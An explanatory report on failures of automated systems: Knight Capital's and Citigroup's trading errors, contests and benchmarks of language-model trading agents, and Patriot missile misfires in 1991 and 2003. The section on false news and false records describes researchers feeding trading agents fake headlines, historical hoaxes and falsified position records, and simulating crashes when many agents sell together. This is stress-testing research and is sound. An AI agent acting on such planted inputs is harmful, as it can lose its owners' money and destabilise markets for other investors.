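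The SEC was especially concerned about "naked" access when it wrote the rule. Customers with this access traded under a broker's identity but bypassed all its checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would place $720 million in orders. At Knight, the broker's own router caused similar damage.

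Brokers had to comply from July 2011, or from November for some parts of the rule. Knight's staff reviewed the firm's controls and judged them adequate. They mostly listed the existing checks and confirmed that these worked, which could not reveal that one was missing, and they did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC found that the router had no adequate check on what it sent, such as a comparison of the orders leaving it with those entering it. If the router had stopped whenever it had traded more shares than the customer ordered, the accident would have ended almost at once.

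The SEC also criticised how Knight responded to earlier mistakes. In October 2011, after a weekend exercise, one of its desks used test data for real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The chief executive's certificate was also defective, because it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule.

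Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was less than 3% of what the accident had cost, so the firm already had a much stronger reason than the law to prevent it. This was the SEC's first case under the rule. The law firm WilmerHale pointed out that brokers could learn from the case what the rule covered, since the SEC had issued no formal guidance. The case showed that the rule covered how brokers install software and deal with old code.

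The rule is still in force, and FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, has a chapter on it in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Firms should fit their limits to their business and document any changes they make during the day, according to ACA Group's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*. Such changes mattered in Goldman's accident, when staff repeatedly lifted the bank's automatic stops while the mistaken orders were going out.

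### Citigroup's mistyped basket in 2022

Knight's software mishandled correct customer orders, whereas the error at Citigroup's London brokerage on 2 May 2022 began with a trader's mistake. Two British regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of large banks and investment firms. The figures below come from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

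The trader wanted to sell a basket (a group of shares traded together) of European stocks worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for dollars. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the program created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The trader did check the total, using a field that multiplied the number of units by the previous day's price. But the price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price, and the field showed −58,000,000, as the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value. The software's badly chosen default helped to hide the human error.

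Next, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader dismissed the rest, which were soft warnings, with one click. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and gave no amount, again because of the missing price data. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final box that showed the remaining total, about $196 billion.

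The FCA traced what happened to the 349 orders:

| Step | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected, for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic checks suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Remained open to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the basket, about 14 minutes after the selling began. The hard blocks had removed more than half of the basket before it reached the trading system, and the automatic checks then suspended most of the rest. The selling algorithm also limited the damage, although nobody had chosen it for that purpose, because it spread each order over the day and so had offered only a small part of the shares. Even so, an index of European shares fell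 by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million a minute.

Human monitoring worked much less well. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders while its staff answered clients' questions about the falling market and searched the news for a cause. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. The trader had found the mistake alone, on a risk screen that showed a fast-growing short position in European shares, and needed several attempts to cancel the orders.

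Both regulators put most weight on the lack of a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion, which would have cancelled the whole $444 billion basket. The London desk added the same limit on 13 May 2022 and cut the maximum for a single stock in a basket from $2 billion to $250 million. Citigroup also tightened a check that suspends an order when the share price moves too far, returning the threshold from 15% to 5%. It had loosened that check in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

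The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024). The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's controls since 2018. Citigroup's own auditors also warned in 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reason to override soft limits.

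The PRA also describes a May 2021 accident at Citigroup that was more like Knight's. Four months earlier, Citigroup had switched off a check in its router because another system already performed it. Because of a bug, this also disabled the router's check for duplicate orders. The router then generated about 600 child orders a second in a single stock, and had produced 1,066,493 by the time staff cancelled the parent order. The exchange noticed the problem before Citigroup's monitoring staff, who received no warning because their alerts depended on the check that the bug had disabled.

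## Language models that trade with real money, 2025 and 2026

Unlike the programs at Knight and Citigroup, which carried out orders that people had placed, a language-model agent decides what to buy and sell. Since late 2025, a startup, a business school and several research groups have tested how well such agents trade. In one contest with real money, the results of six models ranged from a gain of 22% to a loss of nearly 60%. Results also differ between tests, mostly because the models traded different things at different times and luck had a large effect. Experiments that give a model one piece of false information are easier to interpret because everything else stays the same.

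### One trading cycle

Yu, Li and You (2025), in *LiveTradeBench*, describe an agent that trades once a day. Ordinary software first collects the agent's holdings, the latest prices and summaries of recent articles from Google News. It adds a record of the past few days and sends everything to the model as text. The model writes out its reasoning, followed by a list of percentages for dividing the money among the available stocks and cash. The software then turns each percentage into an order:

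order = (target percentage × total value ÷ price) − shares already held

Suppose an agent with $10,000 in total owns 20 shares priced at $100 each, and the model allocates 30% of the money to that stock. The target is 30 shares, so the software buys 10. It records the new holding, and the model uses that record in the next cycle, so an error in the record affects later trades. If the record wrongly showed no shares, the software would buy 30 instead of 10, and half the agent's money would be in one stock.

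*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) splits the model's work into steps. The model looks over 20 stocks, chooses which companies' finances to examine more closely, and decides whether to buy, sell or hold. If its orders would cost more than it has, the software sends them back for revision. Some models miscalculated the number of shares, and some replied in a format that the software couldn't read.

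Language models are slow to make trading decisions by the standards of electronic trading. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, a popular free program in which a model plays the roles of several analysts and a trader, and found that it took more than four minutes to reach a decision.

### Contests and simulated portfolios

In the best-known test, Alpha Arena, the startup Nof1 gave six models $10,000 of real money each in October 2025 and let them trade cryptocurrencies for 17 days without human approval. They could bet on falling prices as well as rising ones. According to *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, all six had the same instructions and received only numerical data, not news.

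Only two models made money. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished with $5,799, Gemini 2.5 Pro with $5,445, Grok with $4,208 and GPT-5 with $4,126. Together, the six models lost almost 30% of their $60,000. GPT-5's balance implies a loss of 59%, but Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* put it at 63%.

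Nof1 then ran a two-week contest in which eight models each traded US technology shares with $10,000 under four sets of conditions. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that together they lost about a third of the money and that only six of the 32 results were profitable. ForkLog wrote that Grok 4.2 won with a 12% return and made money under all four sets of conditions. If so, the other seven models made money in only two of their 28 attempts.

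HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a test in Hong Kong that began in April 2026. Ten models traded major currencies, precious metals and a US stock index at live prices. Each started with $100,000, though the school does not say whether the money was real. After six weeks Qwen was up 9.9% and DeepSeek was down 15.1%. GPT-5.4 kept its positions small and roughly broke even. The school attributes the strongest return to Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in one passage of the announcement, so it is unclear which model did best.

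Yu and colleagues used live prices but pretend money. From August to October 2025, they ran 21 models for 50 trading days on US shares and on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events such as a rise in interest rates. All 21 models gained on shares, but only four did on Polymarket. GPT-4.1 had the best result on shares but lost 34% on Polymarket.

Chen and colleagues tested 13 models by having them trade on replayed prices from March to June 2025. Such a test is fair only if the period is later than the model's training data, which may otherwise include what happened. When they asked GPT-5 about Apple's share price in 2021, for example, it described the movements correctly without searching the web. The models returned between −2.8% and 2.5%, compared with 0.4% for buying equal amounts of all 20 stocks and holding them. Chen and colleagues conclude in their abstract that most models struggled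 to beat this simple strategy, but their table of results shows that eight of the 13 earned more.

| Test | What the models traded | Money | Length | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first contest | Cryptocurrencies | Real | 17 days | −59% to +22% |
| HKU Business School | Mainly currencies | Not stated | 6 weeks | −15.1% to +9.9% |
| LiveTradeBench | 15 US stocks | Simulated | 50 trading days | +1.8% to +6.3% |
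| LiveTradeBench | 10 Polymarket questions | Simulated | 50 trading days | −57.6% to +20.5% |
| StockBench | 20 large US stocks | Simulated, at past prices | 82 trading days | −2.8% to +2.5% |

### Why the results disagree

Results vary most for cryptocurrencies and Polymarket bets, whose prices move far more than those of large companies' shares. Some tests also let the models use leverage, which means taking positions larger than the money behind them. In the Hong Kong test, DeepSeek and Gemini used relatively high leverage, and both had larger falls in value during the test. The agents in LiveTradeBench could only buy or hold cash, so they would usually gain in a rising market whether or not they chose well.

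Results also depend on the period tested. Chen and colleagues compared two stretches of 2025 and found that every model did worse than the buy-and-hold strategy while the market was falling and better than it while the market was rising. One of OpenAI's open models went from last place to first between the two periods.

Another difference is that Chen and colleagues left out trading costs, which Alpha Arena's models had to pay. In the contest on technology shares, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418 with the same instructions. At a hypothetical $2.50 per trade, Grok would have spent about 4% of its $10,000 and Qwen about 35%.

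The software around the model also affects the result. Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, ran five models in four agent designs for two months at live prices and concluded that the design mattered more than the model. But the choice of model can also matter a great deal. In one design, GPT-4.1 earned 40.8% on Tesla shares and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned 10.6%. Holding Tesla would have earned 46.9%.

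### How much 17 days can show

Suppose that a cryptocurrency account typically rises or falls by 6% a day, and that each day's change is independent of the last. Gains and losses partly cancel out, so the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, grows with the square root of the number of days:

6% × √17 ≈ 25%

A trader with no skill would then gain 22% or more about one time in five. If six such traders competed independently, the best of them would gain at least that much about 70% of the time. The true chance is somewhat lower because the real models traded the same few coins, so their results were not fully independent. The 6% is an assumption, but even at 3% a day, the best of six would do as well as Qwen about one time in five.

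The losses are harder to explain by chance. GPT-5 and Grok both finished more than two standard deviations below zero, and the average model lost almost 30%. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Bloomberg (in an article republished by ThinkAdvisor) that models trade at the wrong times, in the wrong amounts and too often. The results are consistent with his explanation, although a model that made very large bets could also have lost this much through bad luck.

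Detecting skill would take a much longer test. An agent with a true advantage of 0.5% a day would multiply its money about sixfold in a year. But if its daily returns had a standard deviation of 6%, its expected gain would take (2 × 6 ÷ 0.5)² = 576 days to reach two standard deviations of its total return, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

The blog Flat Circle, cited by ThinkAdvisor, followed 11 short trading contests and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model made money in only two. Chance alone would produce a profitable model in most contests, so running many of them doesn't separate skill from luck. Repeating the same test is more useful. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times, and Kimi beat the buy-and-hold strategy by an average of 1.5 percentage points, but the standard deviation of its returns was 1.7 points.

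### Results from newer models

The Hong Kong test, which began eight months ago, uses the newest models of any of these trials, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Better general-purpose models do not necessarily earn higher returns. Yu and colleagues compared returns with scores on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes, and found almost no correlation for shares (0.05) and a negative one for Polymarket (−0.38). HKU Business School likewise found that the models with the best scores in its reasoning tests did not earn the most.

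Models do better on narrower tasks. Intelligent Alpha, an investment firm, asks them to predict the direction of companies' earnings estimates. ChatGPT was right 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025, the best result so far. Doug Clinton, who heads the firm, says models tend to improve with each release, but he has a reason to be optimistic because he runs a fund that relies on them.

Public results may also exclude the best systems. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that no AI trading bot he follows has shown a lasting advantage, but that anyone who found one would keep quiet. Large financial firms already use language models to read news and draft memos. According to ThinkAdvisor, they still mostly require human approval for trades with real money.

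### False news and false records

A trading agent relies on accurate news and an accurate record of what it owns. Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, tested both assumptions by giving agents $5,000 each and replaying a month of prices for about 100 stocks on the Nasdaq exchange. At identical prices, one agent that could choose its own tools made 11.6% with genuine news and 5.3% when the researchers added fake stories. Chance may account for part of the gap, because a model can give different answers to the same input.

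A false record did more damage, and how it did so is clearer. The researchers made the record show the same holding of one stock no matter how many shares the agent sold. This agent adjusted its holdings as one of a fixed series of steps, and it sold again in each cycle. It built up a large short position in a rising market and lost 61% of its money. Knight's router failed in a similar way in 2012, when it kept sending orders because it had no count of the shares already bought.

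In another run, the record always showed that the agent owned none of a stock, so the agent kept buying it. The price rose, and the agent made 9.8% instead of 7.8%. Anyone looking only at the returns would have thought the agent was doing well, but it was mistakenly putting more and more money into a single stock. In both runs, a separate file held the true positions, and if the software had checked the record against it before each order, it would have found the error in the first cycle.

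Wang and Saxena tested newer models on false news. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash an account with 300 shares and varied the recent price changes and the news. One headline reported, without naming a source, that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw it. Luna sold 77% of the time when it saw the headline and never traded without it. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares.

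The models also received real hoaxes from the past. The fake press release about Emulex in 2000 went out over a commercial news wire, like any company announcement, and all three models sold everything every time they read it. When they read a false report that hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013, DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold, but Luna nearly always kept its shares, usually replying that the report needed confirmation.

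Gemini's decision to sell depended heavily on whether the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original had. With his name in the text, Gemini sold only 28% of the time, often labelling the tweet as the 2013 hoax. With "the President" in place of his name, it sold 96% of the time. Gemini had apparently matched the text to an old story without assessing whether the claim was plausible, which would not help against a new hoax.

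The study has no human comparison group, so its results do not show that models are easier to fool than people. A hoax also led human investors and older programs to sell Emulex shares in 2000. But a person who falls for a hoax may sell only some of their shares, or take an hour to read the news.

### Four hundred agents in one market

The agents in Wang and Saxena's simulated market trade a single stock worth $100 a share. Other investors buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. Each agent owns 300 shares and makes a trading decision every four minutes, with the same probabilities of buying or selling as the real models.

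Four hundred agents own 120,000 shares. When an ordinary seller sold that many over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the price fell by 2.6%, close to the $2.50 discount at which the other investors would buy shares at that rate. After the fake headline, the agents sold nearly as many in four minutes, or about 470 a second, which by the same arithmetic would require a discount of almost $6. The price fell further than that, to an average low of 9.6% below $100, probably because orders also bunched together and the simulated market became thinner as prices swung. The price recovered within minutes, but the agents' owners had lost 5.2% of their holdings.

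With 100 DeepSeek agents, the headline caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs. With 200 agents it did so in 92% of runs, and with 300 or more it did so in every run.

The researchers then tested three safeguards outside the model. The first froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. The second capped each agent's holding at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3%. The third ignored any headline that a second source had not confirmed. The table gives the average deepest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents.

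| Safeguards | Fake headline | Large ordinary sale | Crash like that of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Holding and loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Checking the news worked only when the cause was false news. The automatic halt worked in every case because it depended on prices, which a fake headline can change only by making someone trade. However, the halt also stopped agents unnecessarily when they moved the price sharply on a quiet day. This happened 0.6 times an hour with DeepSeek and 2.4 times an hour with Gemini, which traded more.

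The loss limit worked because it stopped the agent from trading but didn't sell its shares. When the researchers used stop-loss orders set at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each sale lowered the price and triggered the next agent's stop-loss. Ordinary investors lost money in a similar way on 6 May 2010, when their stop-loss orders were filled at absurdly low prices.

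With faster models that decided every minute, the simulated 2010 crash deepened to 35.9%, because the agents sold again before other investors had absorbed the first sales. The price bands introduced after 2010 did not protect against the fake headline, because they follow a five-minute average, which fell as the market did.

The simulated market has only about as much trading as a little-known stock, and the researchers chose how quickly other investors step in. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash every time. That is about 1% of the agent accounts at Robinhood, but they would all have to own the same stock and read the same headline.

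### Whether agents act alike

Robinhood's customers can choose among several models, but in the simulation, mixing models barely helped against the fake headline. A mixture of all three models still crashed the market in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 400. Varying the timing helped more: when each agent decided on its own schedule, at intervals of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs. With 600 agents, the market crashed in 97% of runs, so varied timing raises the number of agents needed to cause a crash but doesn't remove the danger.

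Earlier evidence was more reassuring. In an experiment that Cook cited, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) found that language models herded less than human professionals, except when the models were instructed to maximise profit. That exception matters because most people who set up a trading agent want it to make money.

Live tests give mixed evidence on whether models trade alike. In the contest on technology shares, Claude and Gemini had the same instructions, but Claude mostly bet on rising prices while Gemini also bet on falling ones. The 21 models in LiveTradeBench, however, often changed their positions in similar ways after large events. During a rise in technology shares in August 2025, they cut their average cash holding from 17% to 7.5% within four trading days. On 13 October, most of them abruptly switched from betting against a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine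 to betting on one, and did not profit from the switch.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, estimates how many independent opinions a large group of such agents contains:

independent opinions = 1 ÷ [(1 − *h*) × (*r* + (1 − *r*) × *H*)]

Here *h* is the share of an agent's view that comes from its own client's circumstances, and *r* is the share of the rest that all models have in common. *H* is the chance that two clients picked at random use the same company's model. Kohli uses 0.4 for *h*, 0.48 for *r* and, based on the companies' shares of chatbot use, 0.66 for *H*. These values give about 2, even with millions of clients. If every client used a different company's model, the number would rise only to 3.5, because the models would still have much in common.

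Kohli then simulated wealth-management agents trading 20 stocks and found that shared opinions mostly moved money from one stock to another and did not make market-wide sell-offs worse. The sell-offs came from automatic rules that reduce many clients' holdings at the same time, for example when prices become volatile. Varying the rules, spreading trades over several days and adding a halt cut the most extreme losses by 63%, whereas using models from more companies changed them by only 0.2%. This agrees with Wang and Saxena's finding that timing and halts matter more than the mix of models, though both results come from simulations.

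Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a different conclusion. They are also economists in the Federal Reserve system, writing in their own names, and Lee co-authored the herding experiment. They argue mathematically that if many agents share a model, adding more agents does not spread the risk of a fault in it, and that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance. Their position is closer to Kohli's than it first appears, because they are concerned with a fault that affects every agent on one model, and varied trading rules would do little about that. Kohli also finds that today's concentration makes the damage from a compromised provider about 5.7 times as large as it would be in a diversified market, though a choice of models would do little about the risk from agents following identical rules.

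### A theft and the response of regulators

Agents have also lost real money outside contests. In March 2025 outsiders got into the control panel of AIXBT, a cryptocurrency bot, and stole about $100,000 of ether from its wallet, according to HeadTopics' *GPT-5 และ Gemini พ่ายแพ้ในการแข่งขัน Alpha Arena ของ Nof1 บน Hyperliquid*. The report is brief and second-hand. The false assumption was that only the owner could reach the controls. HeadTopics advises people never to let a bot withdraw money from their main wallet. That limit would hold even if someone else took control of the bot.

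Public authorities have so far mostly issued warnings and asked questions. The Bank of England said in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown, according to Wang and Saxena. In June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent SEC chair Paul Atkins 13 questions about "correlated trading decisions" and herding by agents at registered brokerages. Neither step imposes a duty on brokers, and ESMA's February briefing on algorithmic trading is not binding either.

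Rules that predate language models still apply when the models trade. The Market Access Rule requires American brokers to block orders above preset limits, whether a person or a model sends them. In the EU, firms that use trading algorithms must be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. But these rules mainly guard against excessive trading by a single firm or customer. If 400 customers' agents each sold 300 shares at $100, each order would be worth $30,000 and involve only shares the customer owned, so it would probably pass the broker's checks. The broker would notice the danger only if it also monitored the combined sales of all its customers' agents.

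## Patriot missile failures in 1991 and 2003

Air-defence software helped decide when to fire long before language models began to trade. The Patriot, a mobile American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, entered service in January 1984. It has failed in opposite ways in two wars. In Saudi Arabia in 1991, a Patriot battery did not fire at an Iraqi missile that then killed 28 American soldiers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen.

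### What Patriot automates

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station, eight launchers and communications equipment. Its computer turns radar echoes into tracks, which record each object's position, speed and course. It then classifies each object, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, largely by how the object flies.

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot system fires only if an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort an interceptor after launch.

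John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, once asked one of the contractor's engineers where the system's automatic mode came from. The engineer said they had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). Safeguard would have intercepted missiles at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when a mistaken launch would have been a minor worry. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly, and the Army at first told units not to use automatic mode. The Army began using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for operators to control each step of an interception.

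### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, a Scud missile struck an American barracks near Dhahran. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that it killed 28 people and wounded 97, and that no Patriot fired at it. The fullest account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO staff checked the Army's explanation against the program's code.

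Patriot's designers expected it to operate in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 mph. They also expected each battery to move often to avoid detection and to run for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed put to guard fixed sites against Scuds, which fly at about 3,750 mph. Alpha Battery, which protected the Dhahran air base, had been running for more than 100 hours without a restart.

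The radar first searches its whole beam for a Scud. When it detects a possible Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last echo to predict where it will appear next. The radar then processes echoes only from a small area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the system confirms that it is a Scud and tracks it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system filters out the real missile's echo and has no target.

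The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the program had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Binary notation has no exact form for 0.1, just as decimal notation has none for one third, and the computer had only 24 bits to store it. Cutting off the remaining digits made the stored value too small by about 0.000000095, as the University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* explains. A hundred hours contain 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the error in the converted time was:

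3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

At 3,750 mph, or about 1,676 metres a second, a Scud travels roughly 575 metres in that time. GAO's own table gives 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres a second. GAO does not explain the difference, but the gate was far off at either speed. Israeli crews had measured a shift of 20% of the gate after eight hours, and Army officials said that the system loses a Scud once the shift reaches 50%. The shift grows in proportion to running time, which allows the last column of this table to be extended from the Israeli measurement:

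| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in GAO's table | Shift at 3,750 mph | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 m | 46 m | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 m | 115 m | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 m | 276 m | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 m | 575 m | 250% |

By this reckoning, Alpha Battery had been unable to track a Scud for about 80 hours before the attack, apparently without its crew knowing.

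The rounding error should have been harmless, however, as the computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out in 1992. The prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if the program converts both times in the same imprecise way, the errors almost cancel. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves less than two millimetres.

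According to Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the errors stopped cancelling because of an incomplete repair. When the Army sent Patriots to the Gulf, programmers added a more accurate time conversion to cope with fast missiles, but they missed some of the half a dozen or so places in the program that needed it. The program then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one. After 100 hours, it would have calculated that two pulses one second apart were 1.34 seconds apart, and looked for the Scud too far along its path. Knight Capital's router also failed after an incomplete update, in which a technician missed one of eight servers.

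### Two weeks of warning

The Army had learned of the problem on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, when the office in charge of Patriot's software received the measurements from data recorders attached to Israeli batteries. American commanders had such recorders too but did not use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

Officials in the software office assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time, so they thought the Israeli case was unusual. They still corrected the software, and released the new version on 16 February. But they did not use the Israeli data to calculate how long a battery could run before it lost its target. A simple proportion would have been enough, since a gate that shifts by 20% in eight hours shifts by 50% in 20 hours.

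On 21 February 1991, the Patriot Project Office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but it did not say how long that was. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so crews could have avoided the problem by restarting the system every few hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Army officials told GAO that the delay was caused by arranging transport in wartime. *Machine Failing* (2024), a scholarly article on software in military accidents, adds that specialists gave the correction low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long. The article attributes such accidents to the way armed forces buy software. Contractors write it to fixed requirements, and soldiers try it only near the end, when it is too late to change much. That could explain why nobody had planned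 for long running times, but it explains the half-finished update less convincingly, because programmers made that update when Patriot was already in service.

The software error kept Alpha Battery from trying to intercept the Scud, but even with a correct clock, the battery might not have saved the soldiers. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

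Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, instantly killing both men aboard. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them. These missiles home in on radars, so the crew believed they were the target, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

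The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry, which named eight contributory factors. One was the Patriot software's rule for recognising anti-radiation missiles. Programmers had based the rule on the many types that exist worldwide, which made it so broad that the Tornado met it when the jet began its descent. The board thought the rule should have been much narrower, covering only the missiles that Iraq was known to threaten the coalition with. If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

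The rule also used identification friend or foe (IFF). A battery sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder in a friendly aircraft replies automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken or the battery may not have the right codes.

That night, the battery could send the encrypted signal, Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder had passed a ground check before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it had answered any signal during the flight. They thought its power supply had probably failed without setting off a cockpit warning. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the launch. The board also counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor,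 though if the transponder had lost all power, it presumably could not have answered in Mode 1 either.

The battery had little contact with the people who knew that friendly aircraft were returning that way. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought the battery's crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had been able to see the wider air traffic. The planners who set the return route had not taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account. There was a procedure for aircraft without working IFF, but the Tornado's crew could not use it because they did not know their IFF had failed.

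The American military's investigation put more weight on the transponder. It concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules, and it found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed those rules among the causes because they did not stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified.

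### An order that launched a missile

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so they put launchers on standby. The software stayed in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

Later in the invasion, by Hawley's account, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. He had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries below him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. It fired a PAC-3, an interceptor that uses its own seeker to find its target as it gets close. With no missile there, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

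The system could not fire while on standby, but the officer lifted standby without realising that the software would act at once. In the Tornado's case, the Patriot crew had decided to fire because of a wrong classification. This time nobody decided to fire, although the officer's order caused the launch.

In an earlier article, *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. A working IFF system might have corrected that error. But in his later, more detailed account, the track was false, so there was no transponder at that spot to reply, and better IFF would probably not have saved White.

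The American investigation traced the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries, as Ricks reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The military took more than 20 months to release the findings. An Army board also recommended a reprimand for the officer at headquarters, saying he had enough information to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. White's father, a former combat pilot, told reporters that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

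### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's defence against missiles in 2003 a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and none of the missiles did any damage. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days, or more than 4,000 for every missile.

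Because there were so many friendly flights, even a rare error could account for a large share of the alarms. If the software had classified 99.99% of these flights correctly, it would still have marked about four friendly aircraft as missiles. With nine real missiles in the same period, almost a third of its alarms would have been false. Patriots actually shot down a friendly aircraft on about one flight in 20,000, but by Hawley's count these shootdowns made up two of the American batteries' 11 engagements, or 18%. A crew could therefore have good reason to trust the software in general and still need to doubt each alarm.

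The board found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army trained operators to trust the software. This approach would make sense under a heavy missile attack but did not suit a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board also found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Air-defence systems did not share enough information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The board cautioned that the incidents had complex causes and that there was often too little data to be certain of them.

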